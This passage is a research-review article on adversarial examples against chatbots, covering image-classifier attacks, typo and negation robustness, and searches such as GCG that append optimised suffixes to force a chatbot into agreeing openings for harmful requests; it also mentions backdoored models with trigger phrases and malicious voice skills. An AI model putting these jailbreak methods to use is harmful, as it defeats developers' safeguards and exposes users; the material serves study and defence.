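# Adversarial examples and privacy leakage in dialogue systems

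## Background on dialogue systems and image attacks

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in writing or speech. Older systems followed hand-written rules or chose replies from a stock of stored sentences. Most current ones generate replies with a language model, a neural network whose internal numbers, or weights, come from training on a very large body of text. These systems are open to two kinds of attack. An attacker may build an input, called an adversarial example, to make the model err or misbehave. Or the attacker may try to extract personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, such as a name with a phone number. This data may come from the training text or from something a person later typed into the system. Both kinds of attack may require only the ability to send messages. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson,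 Sinha and colleagues, 2017) is an early survey that covers both.

The concept of adversarial examples developed in image classification before it was applied to dialogue. In image classification, it has an exact definition, standard attacks and a public record of scores.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A small program splits any text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare or misspelled word is split into several. The model then replaces each token with a list of learned numbers and computes with those.

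Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score z for every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token = v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The surrounding program picks a token from this distribution, either the most probable one or a random draw, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

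In the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs the model over text and adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The model gives every possible reply a probability above zero, including replies the developer would never want. Training on a passage also makes that passage more probable, so the model can learn to reproduce it.

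After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not yet converse, and it may well follow a question with another question. Developers turn it into a chatbot with a template and more training. The template uses special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends and whether it belongs to the operator, the user or the model. After the user's message, the program inserts the token that opens the model's turn, and the model continues the text from there. Fine-tuning on example conversations in this format makes a helpful answer the likely continuation. Developers then add alignment training. Commonly, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce more replies like the preferred ones, including refusals of requests that break the developer's rules. The training changes which continuations are likely, but the model still produces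 replies by continuing text. A refusal is a continuation that training has made likely, and a different input may make it unlikely again.

The context is everything the model receives when it replies: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, stored memories and retrieved documents. Conversation does not normally change the model's weights, so when a chatbot appears to remember an earlier remark, the program has fed that remark in again. In the usual design, the context is a single sequence of tokens. An operator's instruction and a sentence from a web page differ only by the markers around them and by what the model learned about those markers in training.

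### Chatbots, task bots and the reach of an attacker

Henderson and colleagues separate task-oriented dialogue systems, such as those for technical support, from systems for open conversation. The two types differ in how one measures success. A bot that books flights can be judged by whether it booked the right flight, but there is no such test for a chatbot that discusses films. Task bots traditionally used separate components to interpret each message, track the state of the request, and choose and word the response, whereas an "end-to-end" system does all of this with a single trained network. The assistants now in wide use combine the two types, since they are chatbots that can also use tools to search the web, read email or make bookings.

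An attacker's options depend on which part of the system they can access. Ye and Li, in *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants*, divide a chatbot into the client, the network connection, the component that generates replies, and the database that stores message histories and preferences. A user can write anything through the client, over as many turns as they like, and read the replies.

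A third party does not talk to the system directly but can put material where the system will pick it up. For voice assistants, Ye and Li describe malicious "skills", which are add-on programs by outside developers. A skill that books plane tickets can pretend to hand the user over to a fitness program, keep running, and collect health information under the other program's name. The trick relies on users' habit of switching skills in the middle of an interaction, which almost half of the 156 users in a study cited by Ye and Li had tried to do. An assistant that reads web pages and email is much more exposed to third parties, because their text goes straight into its context.

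An insider at the developer or the operator may have access to the training data, the model weights, the operator's instructions and the stored conversations. An outsider can sometimes gain some of this access. Ye and Li give the example of an attacker who publishes a tampered language model that behaves normally except when certain trigger phrases appear, then waits for a developer to build a chatbot on it without checking where it came from.

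Security researchers distinguish two kinds of access to a model. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that the degree of black-box access varies, since a system may limit the number of queries and may return its probabilities or only its final answer. Users of a hosted chatbot have black-box access, while insiders and anyone who downloads a model with public weights have white-box access. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a system that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse is not always true.

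### The adversarial example in image classification

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and assigns it a label. As with text, a loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on an image whose true label is y. Training looks for weights that make the loss small. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for a change d to the image that makes the loss large:

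maximise L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The condition on the right confines the attacker to a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original. The usual distance is the maximum norm ‖d‖∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. Screens and image files divide brightness into 255 steps, and a common bound is ε = 8/255, which lets each value change by at most eight steps. Some studies use Euclidean distance instead.

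The attacker's changes are confined to a small ball around the original image so that the attacker can't succeed by turning a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, since the classifier would then be right to change its answer. Carlini and colleagues explain that the definition assumes small changes leave the true class as it was, so any change of prediction is an error. The ball is a stand-in for "a person would still give the same label" that a computer can check.

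The attack above is untargeted, because any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and minimises L(θ, x + d, t) to push the model towards t. The setting determines which kind of attack matters. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing if the detector labels a harmless program as malware.

### One step, then many

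Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an attack that takes a single step. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The same procedure that trains networks computes it cheaply, though only for someone with white-box access. The attacker keeps just the signs and moves every value by the full allowance:

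d = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The maximum norm limits the change to each pixel value separately, so if the loss were linear, no other d in the ball would increase it more. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a step of ε = 0.25 made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. That bound is large, but MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, and people can easily read the altered digits.

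A linear score shows where the power of so small a change comes from. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, has 150,528 values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score in the same direction, so the total shift is

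8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7

If the score is the log-odds of "dog" against "cat", the attack can lower an image's score from +2.35 to −2.35, which reduces the probability of "dog" from 91% to 9%. A real image would shift somewhat less, because pixel values already close to 0 or 1 cannot change by the full amount. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, they typically shift the score by 8/255 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012, which is nearly four hundred times smaller than the attack's effect. A classifier can therefore withstand ordinary noise and still fail against an attacker who stays within the same bound, and the problem grows with the number of values in the input.

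Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for this reason, because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. The argument has not fully held up. Many modern networks are made of many linear pieces joined together, and the linear account applies only if the original and altered images lie within the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested this in 2019 and found that the path between the two images crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The worked example explains how tiny changes add up, but not why deep networks in particular are so vulnerable.

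If the loss is not linear, the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide to the far side of the ball, and it pays to look again along the way. Projected gradient descent does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The attacker starts at a random point in the ball and repeats

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_now, y)) )

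where α is a small step, 2/255 for instance, and Π is the projection: any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.) One might expect such a search to get stuck at poor solutions. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that a model which withstands this attack will withstand any other attack that relies on gradients alone.

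### Transfer between models

An attacker with black-box access has no access to the target model's gradients, but may not need them because adversarial examples often transfer. An image built to fool one network often fools another with a different design or different training data. The attacker can therefore train or download a substitute model, use white-box access to build an adversarial image against it, and send that image to the target.

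Attack images computed on one model are less effective against another, and how much less depends on how similar the two models are. Mądry and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a network they had trained to resist attack. The network classified 50.0% of the images correctly when the attack was computed on the network itself with seven steps of projected gradient descent. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack images came from a separately trained copy of the same network, and 86.0% when they came from a network of the same design with ordinary training. With no attack, its accuracy was 87.3%.

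### Adversarial training and the current record

That resistant network was the product of adversarial training, still the leading defence for image classifiers. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

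The inner part runs the attack again against the current weights, and the outer part is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with the one-step attack and cut the error rate against it from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger bounds, a network trained this way learns to handle the narrow set of images that one step can produce and has no resistance to attacks that take many steps. Network size also matters, since their smallest networks, when trained against the strong attack, learned only to give every image the same label.

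Progress since then is easy to track because the field agreed on a shared benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two refined versions of projected gradient descent, a search for the smallest change that moves an image into another class, and a black-box attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% under attack. The top-ranked model, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reaches 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged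 Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026.

Two results outside the leaderboard are higher. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% by adversarially training a different type of network, as reported in their 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Ye, Wang and Zhou reported the highest figure, 76.11%, in *DIGN* (November 2026), measured on 9,000 of the 10,000 test images. Their classifier adds fresh random noise to every input, so it is ineligible for RobustBench, which accepts only deterministic models.

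The restriction exists because an attacker facing a randomised model has to average the gradient over many draws of the noise, and an attack that uses too few draws makes the defence look better than it is. When Ye and colleagues tested for this, the robust accuracy of an early version of their system fell from 74.90% to 68.67% as the attacker went from 5 draws per step to 30, while the final version, which also smooths the image, lost less than one point. When they switched the noise off in the unsmoothed version, robust accuracy dropped to 37.38%, below the 46.99% of a comparable network with adversarial training alone, so the protection depends heavily on the noise. Scores for unusual defences have fallen before. MeanSparse, a 2024 model, entered the leaderboard at 75.28% and now stands at 73.10% after an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. For a model that always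 gives the same answer to the same image, 74.97% is the safer figure to quote.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones. On average, the defended models' clean accuracy was 12 points below that of the best undefended model and 7.6 points below that of undefended models of the same or a similar design.

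After almost a decade, the best defences still fail on about a quarter of the images in a small, artificial test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a "toy" problem and count it as largely unsolved. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to models of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with more computing power. They then showed people the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because in roughly one case in ten the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Even for images, then, keeping a change within the norm ball does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

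### Why the definition does not carry over easily

An imperceptible change is even harder to define for dialogue than for images. Henderson and colleagues observed that the image definition "may not generalize well" to language, for two reasons. First, text is discrete. A pixel value can change by eight steps out of 255 without anyone noticing, but there is no token a fraction of the way from "book" to "cancel". Second, readers notice almost any edit to a sentence. Henderson and colleagues therefore settled for edits that people notice but can easily read past, such as misspellings.

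The other reason Henderson and colleagues give is that a generated reply, unlike a classifier's label, has no single correct version to compare it with. A high loss against the expected reply doesn't necessarily mean the reply is bad, because quite different words may mean the same thing and serve the user just as well. Errors are easier to measure when a task has a right answer. Henderson and colleagues point to work by Jia and Liang on systems that answer questions about a document, where one can insert a distracting sentence into the document and count the wrong answers, much as one would count a classifier's wrong labels. One can also count a task bot's wrong bookings. For open conversation, they wrote that how to define an adversarial example was still an open problem.

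## Small edits that change a chatbot's reply

The nearest counterpart to the image attack is an edit that keeps the meaning of a message but changes the reply. Henderson and colleagues tested paraphrases and one-character misspellings (a character removed, replaced or inserted) on a retrieval chatbot, which selects its reply from a stock of existing ones. They trained one copy on Reddit threads about films and another on threads about politics. For each copy, they took 20 base sentences and generated 1,000 misspelled versions and 6 paraphrases of each.

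There was no correct reply to compare with, so the researchers measured how much the replies changed. Their simplest measure scores the similarity of two sentences using learned numerical representations of their words, with 1 as the closest match. In the film data, the misspelled sentences averaged 0.93 against the originals, but the replies to them averaged only 0.67 against the original replies. For paraphrases, the figures were 0.84 and 0.64. The politics copy's replies changed less, with scores of 0.94 and 0.75 for misspellings and 0.85 and 0.77 for paraphrases. In one example, a user says the film *Inside Out* is really funny and the bot agrees that it is hilarious. When the user leaves the second "i" out of "Inside", the bot says it didn't really find the film funny.

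These figures are averages over all the edits, so they describe what someone making accidental typos would typically see. An attacker would try all thousand misspellings and use the most damaging one. The score of 0.67 is also hard to interpret without knowing how replies to unrelated messages would score. The experiment shows that replies changed more than the inputs did, but not that they got worse, since a bot that says it dislikes *Inside Out* has not made a mistake.

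### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

Henderson and colleagues were looking for over-sensitivity, where the reply changes when it should not. A model can also make the opposite error, over-stability, where the reply stays the same when it should change. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give exact conditions for both in a classifier. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, let x′ be the edited input, and let O(x) be the answer a competent person would give. Starting from an input that the model gets right:

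over-sensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x)

over-stability: f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x)

An attack within a norm ball looks only for the first error, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter O. This assumption fails for text. Suppose a patient tells a medical assistant "I can take penicillin". The distance between two strings is usually measured as the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one into the other. Dropping an "l" from "penicillin" is one edit and leaves the meaning unchanged. "I can't take penicillin" is two edits away and should get the opposite reply. "I tolerate penicillin" means the same as the original but is six edits away. A ball of radius two therefore includes the sentence with the opposite meaning but not the paraphrase, and any ball wide enough to include the paraphrase includes both. Training the assistant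 to give the same reply throughout either ball would teach it to ignore a penicillin allergy.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) changed the text while keeping the right answer the same. They added a distracting sentence to the paragraph that a program had to answer questions about. The sentence shared many words with the question but did not answer it. For example, one paragraph reports that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading program named Dean as the 38-year-old.

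Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. The average across sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 when the attacker picked the most harmful of several added sentences. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the same procedure, mostly through unrelated mistakes, and to 89.2 when the added sentence was chosen at random. By the conditions above, this is over-sensitivity, since the answer changed when it should not have. But Jia and Liang traced it to over-stability, because the programs could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it. The same weakness can therefore produce either error, depending on which part of the input is edited.

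### Both errors in task bots

In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested dialogue models for both errors. Their main task was technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, using a million logged conversations. They again used F1, this time to score how well the technical verbs in each reply, such as "install", matched those in the human helper's reply. They scored technical nouns the same way.

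Niu and Bansal define five kinds of Should-Not-Change edits, which should not change the reply. Their two kinds of Should-Change edits reverse the meaning by adding a negation or by swapping a word for its opposite, as in "install" and "uninstall". The table gives the verb scores of VHRED, a network that generates replies. "Retrained" means that Niu and Bansal trained VHRED further on that kind of edit.

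| Edit | Original model, edited input | Retrained model, edited input | Retrained model, ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | – | – |
| Swap neighbouring words | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Drop common words such as "the" | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Replace words from a list of paraphrases | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Reword the sentence with a neural network | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Add grammar errors | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |
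| Add a negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Substitute an opposite | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

Four of the five harmless edits lowered the score. Neural rewording caused the largest drop, though part of it may be legitimate, since human raters gave those paraphrases only 3.26 out of 5 for quality and some had lost information. The two edits that reversed the meaning left the score unchanged, which is a failure because the bot's replies still matched the advice for the original request. Niu and Bansal also compared whole replies, using a word-based similarity measure like the one Henderson and colleagues had used. Similarity to the original replies was 0.69 after an added negation and 0.40 after a neural rewording, so the bot changed its reply more when the meaning stayed roughly the same than when it was reversed.

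Applied to the inputs, the same measure gave 0.70 for the reworded sentences, 0.96 for the negated ones and 0.98 for those with a word replaced by its opposite. It scores sentences with reversed meanings higher than paraphrases, so replacing edit distance with this kind of learned similarity does not solve the penicillin problem. These scores also weaken Henderson's figures, because an input similarity of 0.93 is not evidence that the meaning stayed the same.

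For the harmless edits, retraining was simple. Niu and Bansal paired each edited message with the original reply and trained as usual. That would be wrong for a reversal, where the original reply is the one to avoid, so they used a max-margin loss. With s for the original message, a for the altered one and t for the original reply, the loss is

−log P(t | s) + max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

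The first term is the ordinary training loss. With their margin M of 0.1, the second adds a penalty unless t is at least about 1.1 times as probable after s as after a. A model that had finished ordinary training already met this condition for the human replies, so they replaced t in the second term with the model's own current reply to s.

The retrained models also scored as well or better on ordinary messages. Training on all five harmless edits together raised the verb score on unedited input from 5.94 to 6.74, and human judges preferred the new replies in 49 of 100 comparisons and the old ones in 28. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually lose accuracy when developers make them robust. But this comparison makes the task bots look better than they should, because a score near 6 out of 100 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and extra varied training text may help a weak model whatever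 the text's purpose. The judges also preferred the old replies to those of the model trained on negations, by 41 to 34.

A second task showed an extreme case of over-stability. Two bots, each with a private list of people, had to converse to find the one person on both lists. They succeeded 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word of the conversation with a random one, except for names and other list entries, the bots succeeded 95% of the time, so they were robust to edits because they ignored the other words.

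### Guarantees against word substitution

After retraining on sampled edits, some untried combination may still work. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to rule this out for one family of edits. Each word has a short list of permitted substitutes with similar meanings, and the attacker can replace any number of words at once. A typical film review then has about 10³¹ versions, too many to test.

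Interval bound propagation tracks ranges of values instead of checking each version of the review separately. For each position in a word's list of learned numbers, it records the lowest and highest value among the permitted substitutes, then carries these ranges through the network. If one unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.1 and 0.4 and b between 0.2 and 0.3, its output must lie between −0.7 and 0.2. The result is a range for the final score. If the whole range falls on the side of the correct label, no combination of substitutes can change the answer. If the range includes scores for both labels, the review may still be safe, because the ranges also cover combinations of values that no real sentence produces.

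Including these ranges in the training loss makes them tighter. When judging whether film reviews were positive, the best model was provably correct on every version of 74.2% of the reviews. A search for harmful substitutions lowered its accuracy only to 75.0%, so the guarantee was nearly exact. The same search lowered an ordinarily trained model's accuracy to 7.9%. However, training with the ranges reduced accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%.

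The guarantee covers only the word substitutions on the lists. It excludes inserted and deleted words, so it doesn't cover an added "not". The method could in principle handle typos, but they produce more variants per word. The listed substitutes must also preserve meaning, and words linked through a series of similar words can differ in meaning. When Jia and colleagues grouped words with their neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours and so on, "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible" ended up in one group. The largest gap for chatbots is that the method certifies a label, and when the paper was written it was an open question whether it could give useful bounds for models that generate text.

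Certifying a model against one error can also worsen the other. Chen and colleagues applied a later certified method to BERT, a language model for classification, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Compared with ordinary training, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but that of attacks with opposites rose from 56% to 63%. When they instead trained the model to place synonym edits close to the original and opposites far away, the success rates were about 26% and 34%. Both are lower than with ordinary training, but the protection against synonym attacks is much weaker than with the certified method.

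### Typos and rewording in recent models

Current models handle ordinary noise far better than those of 2018, but it still lowers their accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited the questions in six multiple-choice tests and recorded the fall in accuracy under the most harmful edit of each kind. Word-level edits, such as typos, extra spaces and dropped common words, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may exaggerate its losses. Reasoning step by step helped Claude only a little, reducing its average loss on three word-level edits from 2.8 points to 2.4. Romanou and colleagues point out that the small losses from paraphrases may be partly an artefact, because a language model wrote the paraphrases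 and may have tidied the questions.

Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same questions in several wordings, always taking the most probable token to remove random variation. On short factual questions, GPT-4.1, the newest commercial model tested, answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Yet for 29.7% of the questions, it answered correctly in some wordings and wrongly or not at all in others. A few of these conflicts may come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning, since human checkers accepted between 92% and 98% of the paraphrases as equivalent. Larger models and models that reasoned at length were more consistent.

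An attacker needs only one wording that makes the chatbot fail, so the relevant measure is the worst case. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts a question as failed if any of several equivalent paraphrases draws a wrong answer. Stronger models erred less on single paraphrases but still failed this test on some questions they had originally answered correctly. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or style of language changed.

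### Negation in recent models

Over-stability has persisted. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted "not" or an equivalent. A model fails, for example, if it answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, with a range of 37% to 71% across all eight models. Such questions are odd, and a reader might reasonably take the "not" for a slip, so the rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would ignore a patient's "can't". The pattern is still worrying, because models repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident of them. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that a negation shifts models' internal preference between two answers but that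 the shift often fails to reach the output, which helps explain the failure.

Negation also affects advice, which can be checked for consistency even without an answer key. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas, asking whether they agreed that someone should take an action or that the person should not. Four small open models disagreed with the first statement 76% of the time and with the second 77%, so they mostly gave the same answer to opposite proposals. Commercial models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were generally more consistent, but agreement between models fell from 73% to 59% when "should" became "should not".

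## Searching for inputs that force a chosen reply

An attacker who wants a chatbot to produce one particular reply does not have to start from an ordinary message. Any input will do, as long as the reply comes out. For a target text t, made of tokens t₁ to t_H, the attacker looks for an input x that minimises

L(x) = −log p(t | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Searching for an input that forces a chosen reply is like a targeted attack on an image classifier, except that the target is a text instead of a label and the input doesn't have to stay within a norm ball around an original. Nobody therefore has to judge whether an edited message still means the same as the original. The attacker usually works within a length limit, such as 20 tokens, and cannot change the operator's instructions or the markers around the user's turn. The attack succeeds if the target text appears in the reply.

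### A generator that works backwards

In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a second network, the Reverse Dialogue Generator, which takes the desired reply and writes a message that should provoke it. They attacked a publicly released chatbot, trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, using only black-box access.

They first sent 160,000 Twitter posts to the chatbot, recorded its replies, and trained the generator to predict each post from its reply. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries different outputs and adjusts its weights to make those that earn high rewards more likely. The generator wrote a message for each desired reply, the chatbot answered it, and the reward was the similarity between the answer and the desired reply. This takes many queries during training but doesn't require the chatbot's gradients. In the strongest version of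 the attack, the trained generator proposes 200 messages for a new target, and the attacker sends them all and keeps the one whose answer is closest to the target. For the desired reply "i was there", the generator's message told the chatbot that it had not been invited, and the chatbot answered that it was there.

Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the similarity passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeded for roughly 80% to 100% of the target replies. That threshold is low, because ordinary conversation scores close to it without an attack. The chatbot's answers to real Twitter messages scored between 0.44 and 0.57 on average against the replies people had actually given. The generator's messages raised these averages to between 0.62 and 0.73. A high score is also weak evidence that the chatbot said what the attacker wanted, because the measure compares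 averaged word representations, much like the one whose scores barely changed with negation in Niu and Bansal's experiments.

It was easier to make the chatbot produce sentences it had already given in reply to other messages than sentences written by people. Chatbots of that generation gave bland replies to almost everything, so bland sentences were easier to elicit than specific ones. The input messages were mostly fluent because the language model that generated them was trained on real posts.

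### Why gradients help less with text

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that represents each token, but cannot take a small step along it. The attacker can only swap in another token, whose vector may be too far away for the gradient to be reliable.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and represents each by a single number e. The loss for the attacker's target is (e − 1)² + 1. The current word, "lamp", has e = 0, where the loss is 2 and its gradient is −2. The linear estimate of the loss for every other word is therefore 2 − 2e.

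| Word | e | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| door | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| river | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| stone | 3 | −4 | 5 |
| cup | −1 | 4 | 5 |

The estimate favours "stone" by a wide margin, but swapping in "stone" would cut the probability of the target from 14% to under 1%, while "river" would raise it to 37%. The estimated loss of −4 for "stone" is impossible, since the negative logarithm of a probability cannot fall below zero. If e were a pixel value, the attacker could change it to 0.01, where the estimated loss is 1.98 and the true loss is 1.9801, then measure the slope again and continue in small steps to the best point.

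The estimate is still somewhat useful because it rules out "cup" and ranks the best word among its top two. An attacker can then run the model on both "stone" and "river" and keep the better one.

Another approach, continuous relaxation, lets each position hold a weighted mixture of words while the search is running. The weights can change smoothly, so gradients work as they do for images. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, update the weight w of each word by

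w_new = w · exp(−η g) / Z

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, η sets the size of the step, and Z rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. In the end, though, the attacker has to round each mixture to a single word, and this can ruin the result. In the toy vocabulary, an equal mixture of "cup" and "stone" sits at e = 1 and has the lowest possible loss, but either word alone has a loss of 5. Biswas and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes each mixture towards a single word. After every step they also round the mixtures, measure the loss of the actual text and keep the best text found so far.

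### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The method that made automated search effective against chatbots uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, called it greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. It usually adds a suffix of 20 tokens to the attacker's request and improves the suffix by repeating four steps:

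1. Compute the gradient once, which gives an estimate for every possible replacement token at every position.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw 512 candidates at random from this shortlist, each of which changes one token of the current suffix.
4. Run the model on all 512 and adopt the candidate with the lowest true loss.

The chatbot Vicuna has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, far too many to test. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number for 40 tokens at 1.6 × 10¹⁸⁰. Replacing a single token in a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 options, which the shortlist reduces to 5,120. A full run of GCG takes 500 steps and evaluates 256,000 candidates.

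Zou and colleagues tested how precisely GCG could control a model by trying to make two open chatbots output 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The older method AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%. It works almost the same way, but at each step it chooses one position in advance and draws all its candidates from there, while GCG draws them from every position. Two continuous relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, reproduced none of the strings. All four methods searched over 20 tokens for 500 steps. A model that looks fairly safe under one search can therefore be vulnerable to a slightly different one.

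### Why attackers aim at the opening words

Few attackers need an exact string. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden request would accept any of countless wordings, which makes the goal hard to optimise directly. The attacker would have to generate the whole reply token by token to check a candidate input, and trace the computation back through all of those steps to get a gradient. Targeting a fixed opening for the reply avoids this because the target tokens are known in advance, so the model can score them all in a single pass, each one given those before it.

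Forcing the opening is usually enough because a reply that begins by agreeing will most likely continue with the answer. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model that began with harmful words went on producing harmful text without further help, with a few exceptions. In one, Vicuna swore at the user as the attacker intended and then added that it was joking.

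Zou and colleagues chose an opening for the reply that agrees to the request and restates it. Aiming for a single word of agreement is riskier, because the search may find a suffix that gets the model to ignore the request and agree to something harmless instead. The same kind of opening also fits many requests, so one suffix can work for all of them. They searched for a single suffix to lower the total loss over 25 harmful requests, and it worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2.

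However, the target model may be very unlikely to begin a reply with a stock opening. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested a remedy on Google's open model Gemma-3-12B. They had a copy of the model with disabled safeguards against harmful requests answer the request, then used the first 20 tokens of its answer as the target. On 100 other requests, the resulting suffixes had a median success score more than 1.5 times that of suffixes built for a stock opening. Tests that use only the stock opening therefore underestimate how well this kind of search can work.

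### Tasks with a known solution

Before GCG, alignment training looked like a good defence against automated search. Carlini and colleagues used two existing methods, GBDA and ARCA, to choose 30 tokens of the user's message to try to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA, like GCG, uses gradients to help replace tokens and checks the candidates exactly. With the chosen tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 61% of attempts on LLaMA, which had no alignment training, and in 8% on Vicuna, which did. GBDA succeeded in 10% and 1%, respectively. The attacks on both models were weaker when the tokens came before the question.

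These low figures could mean either that Vicuna had few such inputs left to find or that the search methods were too weak to find them. To determine which, Carlini and colleagues built tasks for which they already knew a solution.

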